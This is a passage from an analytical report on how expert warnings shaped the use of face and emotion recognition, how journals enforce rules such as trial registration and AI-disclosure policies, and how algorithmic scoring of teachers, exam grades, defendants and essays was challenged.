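Buolamwini and her colleagues reported error rates, which the companies promptly reduced. That was a success, but it also weakened the easiest argument against selling the software to the police. The 2019 signatories' civil liberties objection would apply even to perfectly accurate software, arguably with more force, since accurate software is better for tracking people, but public debate had concentrated on bias. ICE's technical reason for retreating from extreme vetting in 2018 was similarly weak, because better technology could remove it.

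Better cameras would not overcome the objection Barrett and colleagues raised. If people scowl in only a quarter of their angry moments, even a perfect scowl detector would miss most anger. Developers might eventually do better by combining faces with voice, posture and context, as Cowen proposes, and AI has been improving fast enough that this can't be ruled out. Even then, the European ban would remain in force, whereas Microsoft could bring its product back.

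A law on emotion recognition was also easier to get than one on face recognition. Europe was already writing a general AI law when the emotion research became prominent, so supporters of a ban needed only an amendment. American researchers asked Amazon to wait for face recognition legislation that Congress was nowhere near passing. Some cities and states did pass limits, but Virginia and New Orleans loosened theirs in 2022, within two years of adopting them.

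The EU's AI Act is stricter with employers who use emotion recognition than with police who use face recognition, so Europe's general strictness doesn't fully explain the difference. The Act restricts live face recognition by police in public places, but with exceptions for searches such as those for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying photos from the internet, which is Clearview's method. Officials could point to criminals caught by face recognition, while few politicians wanted to defend a company's right to score its workers' facial expressions.

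Other causes make the experts' influence much harder to see in the police case than in the emotion case. The protests of 2020 explain the timing of the withdrawals almost completely, and the studies explain at most why the companies chose this particular gesture. In the emotion case the other causes are weaker and differ by decision. HireVue faced a complaint and had a disappointing feature, Microsoft faced a coming law, and legislators in Brussels heard privacy objections. Privacy regulators might well have won some restriction without Barrett. The recital's wording shows that her team's findings reached the legislators, but not that the vote would have failed without them.

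By late 2026 Amazon's suspension depended on the company's choice, and IBM had found work for the British police without breaking its promise. The European ban has been harder to change. The Commission reviewed the Act in November 2025 and, according to UC Today, declined to soften its list of prohibited practices. The list grew on 2 December 2026, when a ban on "nudification" apps, which generate fake sexual images of real people without consent, began to apply.

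## Journals and conferences as enforcers

Most experts who warn against a technology have to persuade someone else to act. Journal editors can enforce their own advice because researchers need publications to win jobs and grants, and editors can refuse to publish their work.

### Trial registration

A company that runs ten trials of a drug and publishes only the three that went well can make a useless drug look effective. Registration guards against this by having researchers enter each trial in a public database before they enrol the first patient, so anyone can notice if the results never appear.

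Weber, Merino and Loder (2015), all editors at The BMJ, traced the proposal to 1986 and noted that it took two decades to become reality. A 1997 US law required sponsors to register some trials of drugs for serious diseases, and the government opened an online registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. But in 2004 registration was still "largely voluntary", according to *Clinical Trial Registration*, a statement by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The committee's members include the editors of The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine.

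In that statement, the editors announced that their 11 journals would stop considering unregistered trials. Researchers starting a trial after 1 July 2005 had to register it before enrolling anyone, and those with older trials had until 13 September 2005. The editors stressed that they spoke only for their own journals.

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) counted the entries before and after the deadline. The first three rows cover trials that tested a treatment, and the last also includes observational studies.

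| Who registered the trials | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| All records | 13,153 | 22,714 |

Most of the increase came in the weeks before and after 13 September. Drug companies had another reason to register, because they were already in trouble for hiding results. In June 2004 the state of New York sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing unfavourable trials of the antidepressant Paxil, and the company settled in August by agreeing to post summaries of its trials online, according to MDedge's *Voluntary Clinical Trials Registration Sought*. The scandal may explain why the editors acted when they did, but not why universities, which New York had not sued, rushed to register in September 2005. More than half of the trials that universities and foundations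 added took place outside the United States. In Japan, too, registrations peaked around the deadline, and *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* names the editors' announcement as the most important factor.

The editors may even have gotten companies to register trials that they had failed to register under the 1997 law. That law covered public and private trials that tested treatments for serious diseases under a federal permit for experimental drugs. The number of registered company trials run under such permits rose from 2,010 to 3,516 in under five months. Some of the added trials were new, but companies should probably have registered others already.

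Refusing unregistered trials worked so well because registering a trial takes a few hours, an editor can look up the registration number in a minute, and a researcher who has spent years on a trial has a lot to lose if the best journals won't consider the paper. By contrast, the lender with unfair software was unlikely to be exposed, and the repair was expensive.

By April 2007 the registry held more than 40,000 trials, and the editors wrote that registration had gone from the exception to the rule (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007, *Update on Trials Registration*). The United States and the European Union later passed laws requiring registration, which is step five on the scale of uptake.

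Companies complied most fully where someone was likely to check. The field for a trial's primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked, was optional, and drug companies left it blank for 24 per cent of the trials they registered that summer. Novartis filled it in for 8 of its 239 trials.

Authors can also take an unregistered trial to another journal. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted to The BMJ between 2019 and 2021 without registering them properly in advance. Of these, 155 later appeared in a journal, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's rules. Only about one in six of the published articles disclosed the lapse. The BMJ had also asked some authors whether they had registered in advance. Of the 72 who had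 registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes. All of these researchers had broken the rule, so the figures do not show how common violations are, but they suggest that breaking the rule often does little more than delay publication.

The rule still seems to increase advance registration. Among 149 published trials of COVID-19 treatments, 69 per cent of those in journals that followed the ICMJE's rules had been registered in advance, compared with 26 per cent of those in other journals, according to *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*. Part of that gap may be because careful researchers choose stricter journals.

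### Asking without refusing

The ARRIVE guidelines, which a British expert group published in 2010, list what scientists should report about animal experiments, such as how they chose the number of animals and assigned them to groups. Many journals endorsed them, but reporting hardly improved.

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether a direct request would improve compliance. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE in 2015 into two groups. In one group, the journal emailed authors that they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where each item appeared, before their paper could proceed. It handled the other group as usual. Trained assessors who did not know which group a paper was in then scored the 672 accepted papers.

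No paper in either group met all 38 requirements. The typical paper met 36.8 per cent of the relevant requirements in the control group and 39.5 per cent in the checklist group. Compliance improved significantly on only one requirement. The share of papers describing how the animals were kept, including food, light and temperature, rose from 52 to 74 per cent.

The checklist was optional, although the email made it sound compulsory. If authors ignored two requests, their paper went forward anyway, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group never had a completed checklist. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could tick every box without changing the paper and still get published.

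However, the ARRIVE request was also harder to satisfy than the registration rule. An editor can verify a registration number quickly, but even the trained assessors often disagreed about whether a paper met some of the ARRIVE requirements. The request also arrived after the experiments were over, too late for a scientist to calculate in advance how many animals the study needed. Hair and colleagues point to ten Nature journals that made a different checklist compulsory for revised papers, and where reporting improved compared with similar journals. They suggest that journals concentrate on a few important items and check them.

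Conference organisers have had similar trouble. A large annual meeting of eye researchers required authors to supply registration details for clinical trials, but a reader could have traced the registration of only 48 per cent of the randomised trials presented in 2007, rising to 70 per cent in 2009. Scherer, Sieving and colleagues (2012), in *Can We Depend on Investigators to Identify and Register Randomized Controlled Trials?*, found that many authors had not even classified their randomised trials as clinical trials.

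### The paper on criminal faces

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that its researchers had written software that could tell from a photograph whether someone was a criminal, with 80 per cent accuracy and no racial bias. According to the press release, Springer Nature, one of the largest scientific publishers, would publish the paper.

The Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of scholars, responded with an open letter to Springer dated 22 June. Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality* reported about 1,700 signatories. They asked Springer to withdraw its offer of publication, explain how it had evaluated the paper, and condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. They also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies in future.

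The signatories argued that nobody could build such a system without racial bias, because "the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased". The software learns from records of people who were arrested or convicted. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the software will learn to associate Black faces with crime. The high accuracy scores in recent papers are also doubtful, and *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) argues that they are an illusion. For example, a program can do well if all the criminals' pictures are mugshots and everyone else's are portraits from the web, because it only has to recognise a mugshot.

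Springer Nature said that it would not publish the paper, but this was less of a quick victory than it looked. The publisher had never accepted the paper, according to a statement later added to MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020). The series editor had decided on 16 June, after peer review, to reject it, and told the authors on 22 June, the date on the letter.

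If those dates are right, the letter did not cause the rejection. Coalition for Critical Technology's *Who We Are* says more than twenty scholars contributed to early drafts, so the editor might have heard about their objections before the letter came out. But the publisher credited the rejection only to the reviewers. The case is better evidence that ordinary peer review can stop a bad paper. The letter's larger requests, for a public condemnation and an industry-wide refusal, were still unmet when the signatories promised to keep pressing for them.

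Around the same time, Hashemi and Hall retracted a different paper, on detecting "criminal tendency" from facial images, from the Journal of Big Data. The retraction note cites only their failure to seek ethics committee approval before using people's biometric data. It does not address whether a face can reveal criminal tendencies. Editors can check whether a committee approved a study much more easily than they can judge whether a whole line of research is harmful.

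### Research on Uyghurs and Tibetans

Yves Moreau, a professor of engineering at the University of Leuven in Belgium, has also relied on rules about consent. He has spent years asking journals to retract studies of the DNA of Uyghurs, Tibetans and other Chinese minorities. By August 2020 he had compiled a dossier of roughly 80 papers. He told Retraction Watch that more than 100 articles on the forensic genetics of Tibetans and Muslim minorities had at least one co-author from the Chinese police, the judiciary or a related institution (*Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted*, 2020).

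Moreau argues that people cannot freely refuse when the police ask for their blood, even if a paper reports that everyone consented. Most of these papers concern DNA rather than AI, but Moreau says the police monitor Uyghurs with a national DNA database together with cameras and face recognition (Pesquisa FAPESP). Chinese companies have also offered to recognise Uyghur or Tibetan faces in government contracts, according to a news report reposted by the blog Yongtalong (2024).

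Journals have retracted more than 20 of the papers, slowly:

- One journal retracted a study of Chinese minorities in August 2020 because it failed to meet the journal's ethical standards.
- Springer Nature retracted three papers in 2021. The Intercept (2021) reported that the last of them, in *Human Genetics*, followed a two-year campaign by Moreau.
- *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers in February 2024, a count given in Improve the News' *18 Chinese Genetics Papers Retracted Over Human Rights Concerns*. Moreau had first complained to its editor in March 2021, according to Taipei Times (2024).

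Moreau's influence is much clearer than that of the letter to Springer because he named particular papers, the editors investigated them, and the retractions followed on the grounds of consent or ethics approval that he had raised. But he had to keep pressing for years, and most of the papers with police or judicial co-authors may still stand. Editors have also resisted broader demands. South China Morning Post's *China's genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns* reports that several scientists on the board of a major US publisher resigned over the issue, but that a publisher rejected boycotting all research from one country and preferred to judge each paper separately.

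### Chatbots as authors

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some researchers wanted to credit AI systems as authors. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, issued guidelines against this because they wanted a human to take responsibility for the work. They also told authors to disclose any use of AI.

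The authorship rule should be easy to enforce, since an editor can read the list of authors, and a researcher loses nothing by leaving a chatbot off it. There seems to be no published count of papers that break the rule, but The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* reports that most journals have adopted it. At least one conference, at Stanford, deliberately departs from the rule by requiring authors to list an AI system first.

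The disclosure rule has fared much worse. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70 per cent had an AI policy by January 2025, nearly always one that required disclosure. They used statistical signs of AI-written text to estimate its share in 5.2 million papers, and found that the share grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1 per cent, disclosed using AI for writing.

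The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in early 2025. Even then, He and Bu estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. Their method cannot distinguish papers where AI only corrected the grammar, which some journals may not expect authors to declare. They also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have any effect.

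Other disclosure rates are higher, though still far below reported use. Disclosure of AI use at BMJ's journals rose from 4.5 per cent in April 2024 to 7.3 per cent that October, according to a summary by Awesome Capital (2026). Sixty-two per cent of researchers say they have used AI at some stage of their work, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use and What Publishers Should Not Do* (2026).

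An author who discloses using a chatbot may expect closer scrutiny from reviewers, while one who doesn't will almost certainly escape notice, because editors cannot reliably prove that a chatbot wrote a particular paragraph. Authors therefore have an incentive not to disclose, and a journal's power to refuse a paper is of little use against violations its editors cannot detect.

### Where the power to publish stops

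Journal editors decide what gets published, but they don't decide how AI is used on people, and they can't take customers away from the companies that sell it. In June 2020, after Amazon and others had suspended or ended some sales of face recognition, Vice's *Over 1000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime* reported that 45 more companies had been asked whether they would stop selling it to the police, and most had not responded.

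No company or police force is known to have changed a deployed system because a journal refused or retracted one of these papers. Harrisburg University came closest to a concession when it removed its press release. Retracting a paper about Uyghur DNA does not remove anyone's DNA from a police database. Deployers rarely explain why they change a system, so an effect could have gone unnoticed, but the influence of published criticism is better documented. When Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition, it cited the lack of scientific consensus, which researchers had established through such criticism.

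Journals have more power over companies that need them to sell their products. By October 2005 the 20 largest drug companies by US sales were all registering trials, because doctors learn about new drugs from journals. An AI company can announce a model on its own website, and customers can try it the same day. Journals would gain similar power over AI companies only if buyers demanded published evidence, for example if hospitals bought only software tested in a registered trial.

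Refusing to publish also makes it harder for outsiders to see what researchers are doing. Moreau could identify papers with police co-authors because the journals had printed the authors' names and employers. If every journal had rejected the papers, the police could have continued the research, and he would have had less to investigate. He thinks journals should still refuse, so that they are not complicit and the researchers get no academic credit. Losing that credit is a real penalty for a university scientist, but it means little to a company's engineers if their employer never wanted them to publish.

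## Scoring teachers, pupils and defendants

Judges, unlike journal editors, have a say over school districts and courts that buy scoring software. When a public body uses a score to dismiss a teacher or lower a pupil's grade, that person can ask a court whether the body broke the rules that bind governments, such as the duty to follow a fair procedure. Such a lawsuit can force an agency to stop using the score even if no law mentions algorithms. In a negligence claim, a professional society's position can help define the standard of care. Here the judge decides whether the agency acted lawfully, and an agency can ignore good professional advice without breaking the law.

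Between 2013 and 2020, experts warned public bodies about automated scores for teachers, exam candidates, defendants awaiting trial and pupils' essays. The agencies backed down over teachers and exam candidates, where people could show a judge or a newspaper exactly what they stood to lose. They mostly kept using the scores for defendants and essays.

### Value-added scores for teachers

A value-added model estimates how much a teacher has raised pupils' test scores. It predicts each pupil's score, mainly from earlier results, and compares the prediction with the actual score. A teacher whose pupils beat their predictions on average gets a high score.

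From 2011 the Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a model licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the gap by its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate. Any result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. A teacher whose pupils gained 3 points less than average would be in the lowest category if the standard error was 1.4 points (a result of −2.1), but one category higher if it was 1.6 (−1.9). Having about 30 per cent more pupils could reduce the standard error from 1.6 to 1.4.

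In 2012 Houston made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

In April 2014 the American Statistical Association warned in its *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* that most studies attribute between 1 and 14 per cent of the variation in pupils' test scores to teachers, and that rankings can change substantially with a different model or test. Averaging several years of data reduces random error, but it does not correct a model's consistent bias against teachers of particular kinds of pupils. The association also acknowledged evidence in favour of the models. When researchers assigned teachers to classes at random, teachers with high earlier scores tended to get better results the next year, although the correlation was generally below 0.5.

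The association asked for very little. It wanted users to employ skilled statisticians and publish the uncertainty in every score, and it said it did not mean to "promote or condemn specific uses". SAS could therefore agree with the statement. SAS's *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) objected to press reports that the statement was a blow to value-added modelling and maintained that EVAAS already largely followed the advice. The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* also read the statement as an account of strengths and weaknesses rather than a verdict for or against value-added models.

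Journalists made the statisticians' advice sound firmer than it was. In November 2015 the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the main society of education researchers, published its own warning about the models' technical limits. According to AERA, the Washington Post's coverage noted that the statisticians had previously cautioned against using the scores for personnel decisions. The statisticians' advice had stopped just short of that.

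### The Houston ruling

The Houston teachers' union sued in the spring of 2014, within weeks of the statisticians' statement, so it must have been preparing the case already. Education Week (2017) described the suit as one of more than a dozen that teachers' unions filed around the country at about the same time.

The union made two main arguments. The statistical one was that the scores were biased against teachers of certain classes, swung widely from year to year and disagreed with other measures of good teaching. These claims are close to the association's concerns, and the union lost on them. To strike down a policy as irrational, an American court must find that it has no reasonable connection to a legitimate goal. In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith held that this loose standard lets governments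 use "blunt tools" that produce only marginal results. The economist Jesse Rothstein, one of the union's experts, had agreed under questioning that there was pretty good evidence linking EVAAS scores to effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising test scores.

The other argument was about procedure, and it succeeded. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process entitles most public school teachers to know why they are losing their jobs, in enough detail to show any mistake. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which did not audit the scores. Rothstein could not reproduce them, although he had far more access than any teacher would get. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for every teacher, and that might change other teachers' scores.

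Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had been fired over drug tests. An appeals court had overturned those dismissals because the laboratory had destroyed the samples, so the controllers could not have them retested.

Smith therefore relied on due process and never mentioned the American Statistical Association. Academic doubts helped a little, because the district admitted that value-added scoring, unlike drug testing, was the subject of "vigorous academic debate", and Smith thought this made the teachers' case stronger than the controllers'. The statisticians were among many who had contributed to that debate, but only the union's expert witnesses clearly mattered to the ruling.

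The ruling only allowed the procedural claim to go to trial. The district settled in October 2017. It stopped using EVAAS and paid $237,000 of the union's legal costs, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). It also agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union that backed the case, said this ended the practice in Houston because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. But the district had already let its SAS contract lapse in 2016, while the lawsuit was pending, and told the court that it was still considering value-added models, including EVAAS.

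The number of teachers who lost their jobs over the scores is uncertain. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, wrote that Houston dismissed 221 in one year. She is a prominent critic of test-based evaluation, and the court record supports a smaller number. The union identified 12 members whom the district had moved to dismiss, which was enough to bring a case. All 12 resigned, retired or took other posts before they could be dismissed. The district also approved severance packages for dozens more teachers whose performance it had criticized.

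Congress had meanwhile removed the main federal pressure to use such scores. From 2009 the Obama administration offered states grants, and later exemptions from the No Child Left Behind Act, in return for tying teacher evaluation partly to pupils' progress. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced that law in December 2015, barred the education secretary from dictating how states evaluate teachers, though states could still use the models. The National Council on Teacher Quality, a research group that favours measuring teachers by pupils' progress, counted 43 states that required such data in evaluations in 2015 and 34 in 2019. The statisticians probably had little influence on the new law, which suited both Republicans who disliked federal control of schools and unions that disliked the scores.

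Under a 2019 law, Texas pays extra for teachers whom their districts designate as highly effective. The designation depends partly on pupils' progress, which districts may measure with a value-added model. The Houston argument would be much weaker against this use of pupil data, because a federal court had held in a Tennessee case that teachers have no constitutionally protected interest in a bonus.

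### England's 2020 exam grades

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. More than a million pupils needed grades for GCSEs, which they take at about 16, or for A levels, which decide most university places. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to produce calculated grades with a similar distribution to previous years. Officials had already warned him that adjusting teachers' predictions "may lead to a high level of challenge", according to the *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025), given to the public inquiry into the pandemic.

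Ofqual had good reasons to lower the teachers' grades, but it had to decide how. Some schools that usually had an ordinary spread of results had submitted no grades below an A. Using the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A levels at B or above from 51.1 per cent in 2019 to 65 per cent, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

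Ofqual asked teachers to grade and rank their pupils in each subject. It then worked out which grades each school should get and handed them out in rank order. One example is a school with 20 pupils in A-level chemistry, where over the previous three years 10 per cent of chemistry pupils got an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 20 per cent a D. If the 20 pupils had similar GCSE results to their predecessors, the model would give an A to the top two in the ranking, a B to the next six, a C to the next eight and a D to the last four.

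If the teachers thought five pupils deserved an A, three of them would drop to a B. An outstanding, top-ranked pupil could not get an A*, the highest grade, because nobody at the school had got one recently. If this year's group had done better at GCSE, Ofqual would have raised the school's share of As, perhaps from 10 to 15 per cent. The extra A would then go to the pupil ranked third, even if that pupil's own GCSEs were mediocre.

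The statistics were useless for classes of five or fewer pupils, so Ofqual kept the teachers' grades. For groups of up to about 15, it combined those grades with the statistics. Private schools have more small classes, so their pupils gained more from teachers' optimistic grades. Ofqual knew this, but argued that private schools would have gained even more without any adjustment.

Ofqual also overstated the model's accuracy. It tested the method on 2019 results using rankings taken from pupils' actual grades, whereas teachers had to guess the order. It reported that 96.4 per cent of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a one-grade difference can lose a pupil a university place.

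### The statisticians' offer

The Royal Statistical Society (RSS), the British counterpart of the American association, began raising concerns in April. It pointed out that teachers cannot reliably rank pupils in the middle of a class, and asked whether schools' results were stable enough to be relied on so heavily. It also offered Ofqual two of its fellows as independent advisers.

Ofqual replied that the fellows would first have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The society's president and vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), wrote to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates government statistics, that this would have stopped the fellows from commenting on the choice of model for some years. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, denied this in a letter that Ofqual (2020) published. He wrote that the agreement covered only confidential information, and that anyone could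 discuss the details of the model once Ofqual had released them.

Both sides were partly right. Signatories could have criticised whatever Ofqual chose to publish. But in their second letter, Ashby and Witherspoon (2020) explained that anything else signatories learned, such as how officials had settled the limit on grade inflation, would have stayed secret for five years. Part of this was public because the law required the minister to publish his direction to Ofqual. The reasoning behind the trade-offs was not public, and outside statisticians most needed to examine that reasoning.

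The delay did more damage than the agreement's wording. The society sent its questions about the agreement on 13 May. Ofqual took 51 days to reply and didn't address most of them. By then the society had given its evidence to Parliament's education committee. On 7 July the committee called on Ofqual to publish the model immediately, according to the website of its chairman, Robert Halfon. Ofqual published the details on 13 August, the day A-level pupils got their results.

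### The reversal

That day about 40 per cent of A-level grades came back lower than teachers had proposed. Four days later Williamson announced that pupils would get the grades their teachers had proposed.

There were several other pressures that week. Scotland had dropped a similar system days before the English results. A petition drew about 250,000 signatures, and ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges* predicted at least three court cases. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old in London, had the best-prepared case. His lawyers wrote to Ofqual on 12 August, before he had any results, as they prepared to seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has exceeded its powers or acted irrationally. Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020), published by the chambers of one of his barristers,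 attributes the reversal to this threat. No judge ruled on the case, so it is unclear whether it would have succeeded.

Taylor gave MPs a different explanation in September. In his statement, which Ofqual (2020) published, he said that pupils would not accept a lower grade from a statistical prediction without having had the chance to sit an exam, and that a better algorithm would have made little difference. He had an interest in saying so, because it spared Ofqual's design from blame. But Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all introduced and then withdrew similar models, which supports him. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which had agreed to the RSS's request for a review, also concluded in 2021 that any grading model would have struggled to win public confidence.

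The RSS did not get the better model, independent advisers or early publication it had wanted. The government instead abandoned the algorithm and adopted teachers' grades, which the society had warned would be too high. On the scale of uptake, the society's advice reached step two, since Ofqual answered it without changing its plans. The algorithm reached step four, but mainly because of public anger. When the government cancelled exams again in January 2021, Williamson told Parliament that he would trust teachers rather than algorithms. No rule prevented him from trying another model, so his decision looks like a small example of the kind of norm Finnemore and Sikkink describe.

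### Risk scores for defendants

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. Many judges set money bail, and people too poor to pay stay in jail. Reformers hoped that risk assessment tools would let judges release more people safely. The best-known tool, the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for nine facts, such as age, past convictions and missed court dates, and gives the judge a score.

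In July 2019, 27 researchers from Harvard, MIT, Princeton and other universities signed a statement against pretrial risk assessment tools. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019), they argued that many tools define flight and danger too broadly and that none can adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. A tool might count a missed payment as a failure, although the legal question is whether the defendant will flee or hurt someone. Because the tools rely on arrests and convictions, they also label people of colour as dangerous more often. The signatories thought no technical fix would solve these problems and recommended other reforms. They sent letters to political leaders in California and Missouri and to an Illinois Supreme Court commission, and three of the researchers who wrote the statement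 criticised the tools in an opinion article, *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools*.

Other scholars disagreed, and three of them wrote a reply urging reformers to think twice before giving up on the tools, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Flawed*. A poor score may still be better than a judge's hunch, and the researchers did not show that judges do better without the tools. But the tools cannot bring about the promised releases if judges ignore the scores. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges released somewhat more people after a law required them to consider a risk score, but moved back towards their old habits within a few years. Robinson and Koepke (2019), in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, also found it unclear whether the tools reduce jailing in the long run. Robinson had signed the 2017 letter against extreme vetting.

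In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted the tools, withdrew its support. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) attributes the change to a year of studying and listening that had convinced it there could be "no pretrial justice without racial justice". The researchers' statement had come out seven months earlier, but racial bias had been the main complaint of more than 100 civil rights and community groups in 2018, so those groups may have influenced the institute more. Its later paper, *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), relied more on technical evidence. It cited an accuracy figure of 0.644 for the Public Safety Assessment's predictions of missed court dates. This means that, given one defendant who missed court and one who attended, the tool would give the first a higher risk score about 64 times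 in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

The institute did not run any courts, so its change of mind did not itself change deployment. The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* reports that a few weeks earlier, Ohio's Supreme Court had dropped a plan to provide the tools to every judge in the state. This concession stopped an expansion but did not remove tools that Ohio courts already had.

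Courts elsewhere kept using risk scores. New Jersey, which almost abolished money bail in 2017, was still giving its judges Public Safety Assessment scores in 2025, and federal courts were still using a tool of their own. Illinois ended money bail in 2023 and lets judges consult a risk tool, but they cannot deny release based on a score alone. That rule partly reflects the critics' concerns. There seems to be no recent national count of places using these tools. The clearest threat to these systems in 2026 comes from supporters of money bail. In August 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to identify places that had largely ended money bail, so that it could cut their federal funds.

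The profession that runs the tools has considered the statement and rejected its conclusion. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), published by NAPSA, the association of pretrial agencies, lists the researchers' statement among its sources but reports that most studies found no bias. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022) defend the tools on similar grounds in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. The statement therefore reached step two nationally.

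Defendants have also had little success in court. In the leading case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned sentencing rather than bail, Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a score from secret software as long as it did not determine the sentence. Houston's school district also argued that the score was only one factor, but it failed because its written targets showed otherwise. Judges rarely leave such records, so neither a jailed defendant nor a reporter can usually tell whether the score made any difference.

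### Machine scoring of essays

In April 2013 the National Council of Teachers of English, the main US society for English teachers, adopted a position statement against scoring pupils' writing by machine. States were planning new tests, and a study the year before had found that software gave essays much the same marks as human graders. The council replied that computers rely on cruder measures to reach those marks. Software might judge vocabulary by the length and rarity of words, or the development of an idea by the number of sentences in a paragraph, and miss whether an argument makes sense. A pupil who learned how the software scored essays could do well with empty prose. Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, later made the same point with a program that generated nonsense essays, which scoring software gave high marks.

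Texas adopted machine scoring anyway, ten years later. In 2023 it redesigned its state tests, known as STAAR, to include far more written answers. These would have been expensive to score by hand, so in December 2023 the Texas Education Agency began using software that learns to score each question from about 3,000 answers that people have already scored. People check about a quarter of the results, including those the software is unsure about. The agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year and to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000.

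The results that followed were hard to interpret. About eight in ten written answers on one English test that December scored zero. The agency said this was because most students who take the test in the autumn have failed it before. Dallas schools later asked for several thousand tests to be rescored, and district officials reported that more than four in ten marks went up. Dallas presumably picked the marks it most doubted, so the general error rate must be lower. A family can ask for a human rescore but has to pay $50 unless the mark improves.

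School districts had more at stake than any single pupil, because test results count toward the A to F rating that the state gives each school. In August 2024 several districts sued to block that year's ratings, partly over the computer scoring. A judge halted publication, but an appeals court lifted the order in July 2025, and the agency published the ratings the next month.

The council's warning scores step one. Texas had little reason to respond to a statement from 2013, and some of the council's objections were out of date because newer software does more than count words. The council's deeper complaint, that pupils will tailor their writing to the software, applies to any automated scorer, but the damage would appear slowly and wouldn't be visible in any one pupil's results.

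### Ammunition for litigants and the press

| Warning | Step reached by the experts' request | Delay | Who was visibly harmed | What the agency faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher scores, 2014 | Two | Three months to SAS's reply, three years to the ruling | Named teachers who lost their jobs | A lawsuit and $237,000 in legal costs |
| Exam grades, 2020 | Two (the algorithm itself: four) | About four months from first warning to withdrawal | Pupils with lower grades, all on one day | Threats of judicial review, a huge petition and chaos in university admissions |
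| Risk scores, 2019 | Two | Seven months to the institute's reversal | Few people who could show that a score had jailed them | Almost no cost for continuing |
| Essay scores, 2013 | One | Ten years, then adoption | Some pupils with doubtful marks | A failed lawsuit, against savings of at least $15 million a year |

The statements mattered mainly because critics could use them, and they helped journalists and politicians more than lawyers. Education reporters asked the RSS many questions in the weeks before the English results, and MPs cited its evidence when they demanded that Ofqual publish the model. Parfitt-Ford's lawyers complained that the algorithm graded the school and not the pupil, which is close to the society's objection. But they may not have needed statisticians to point this out, because Scotland's results had already made it visible.

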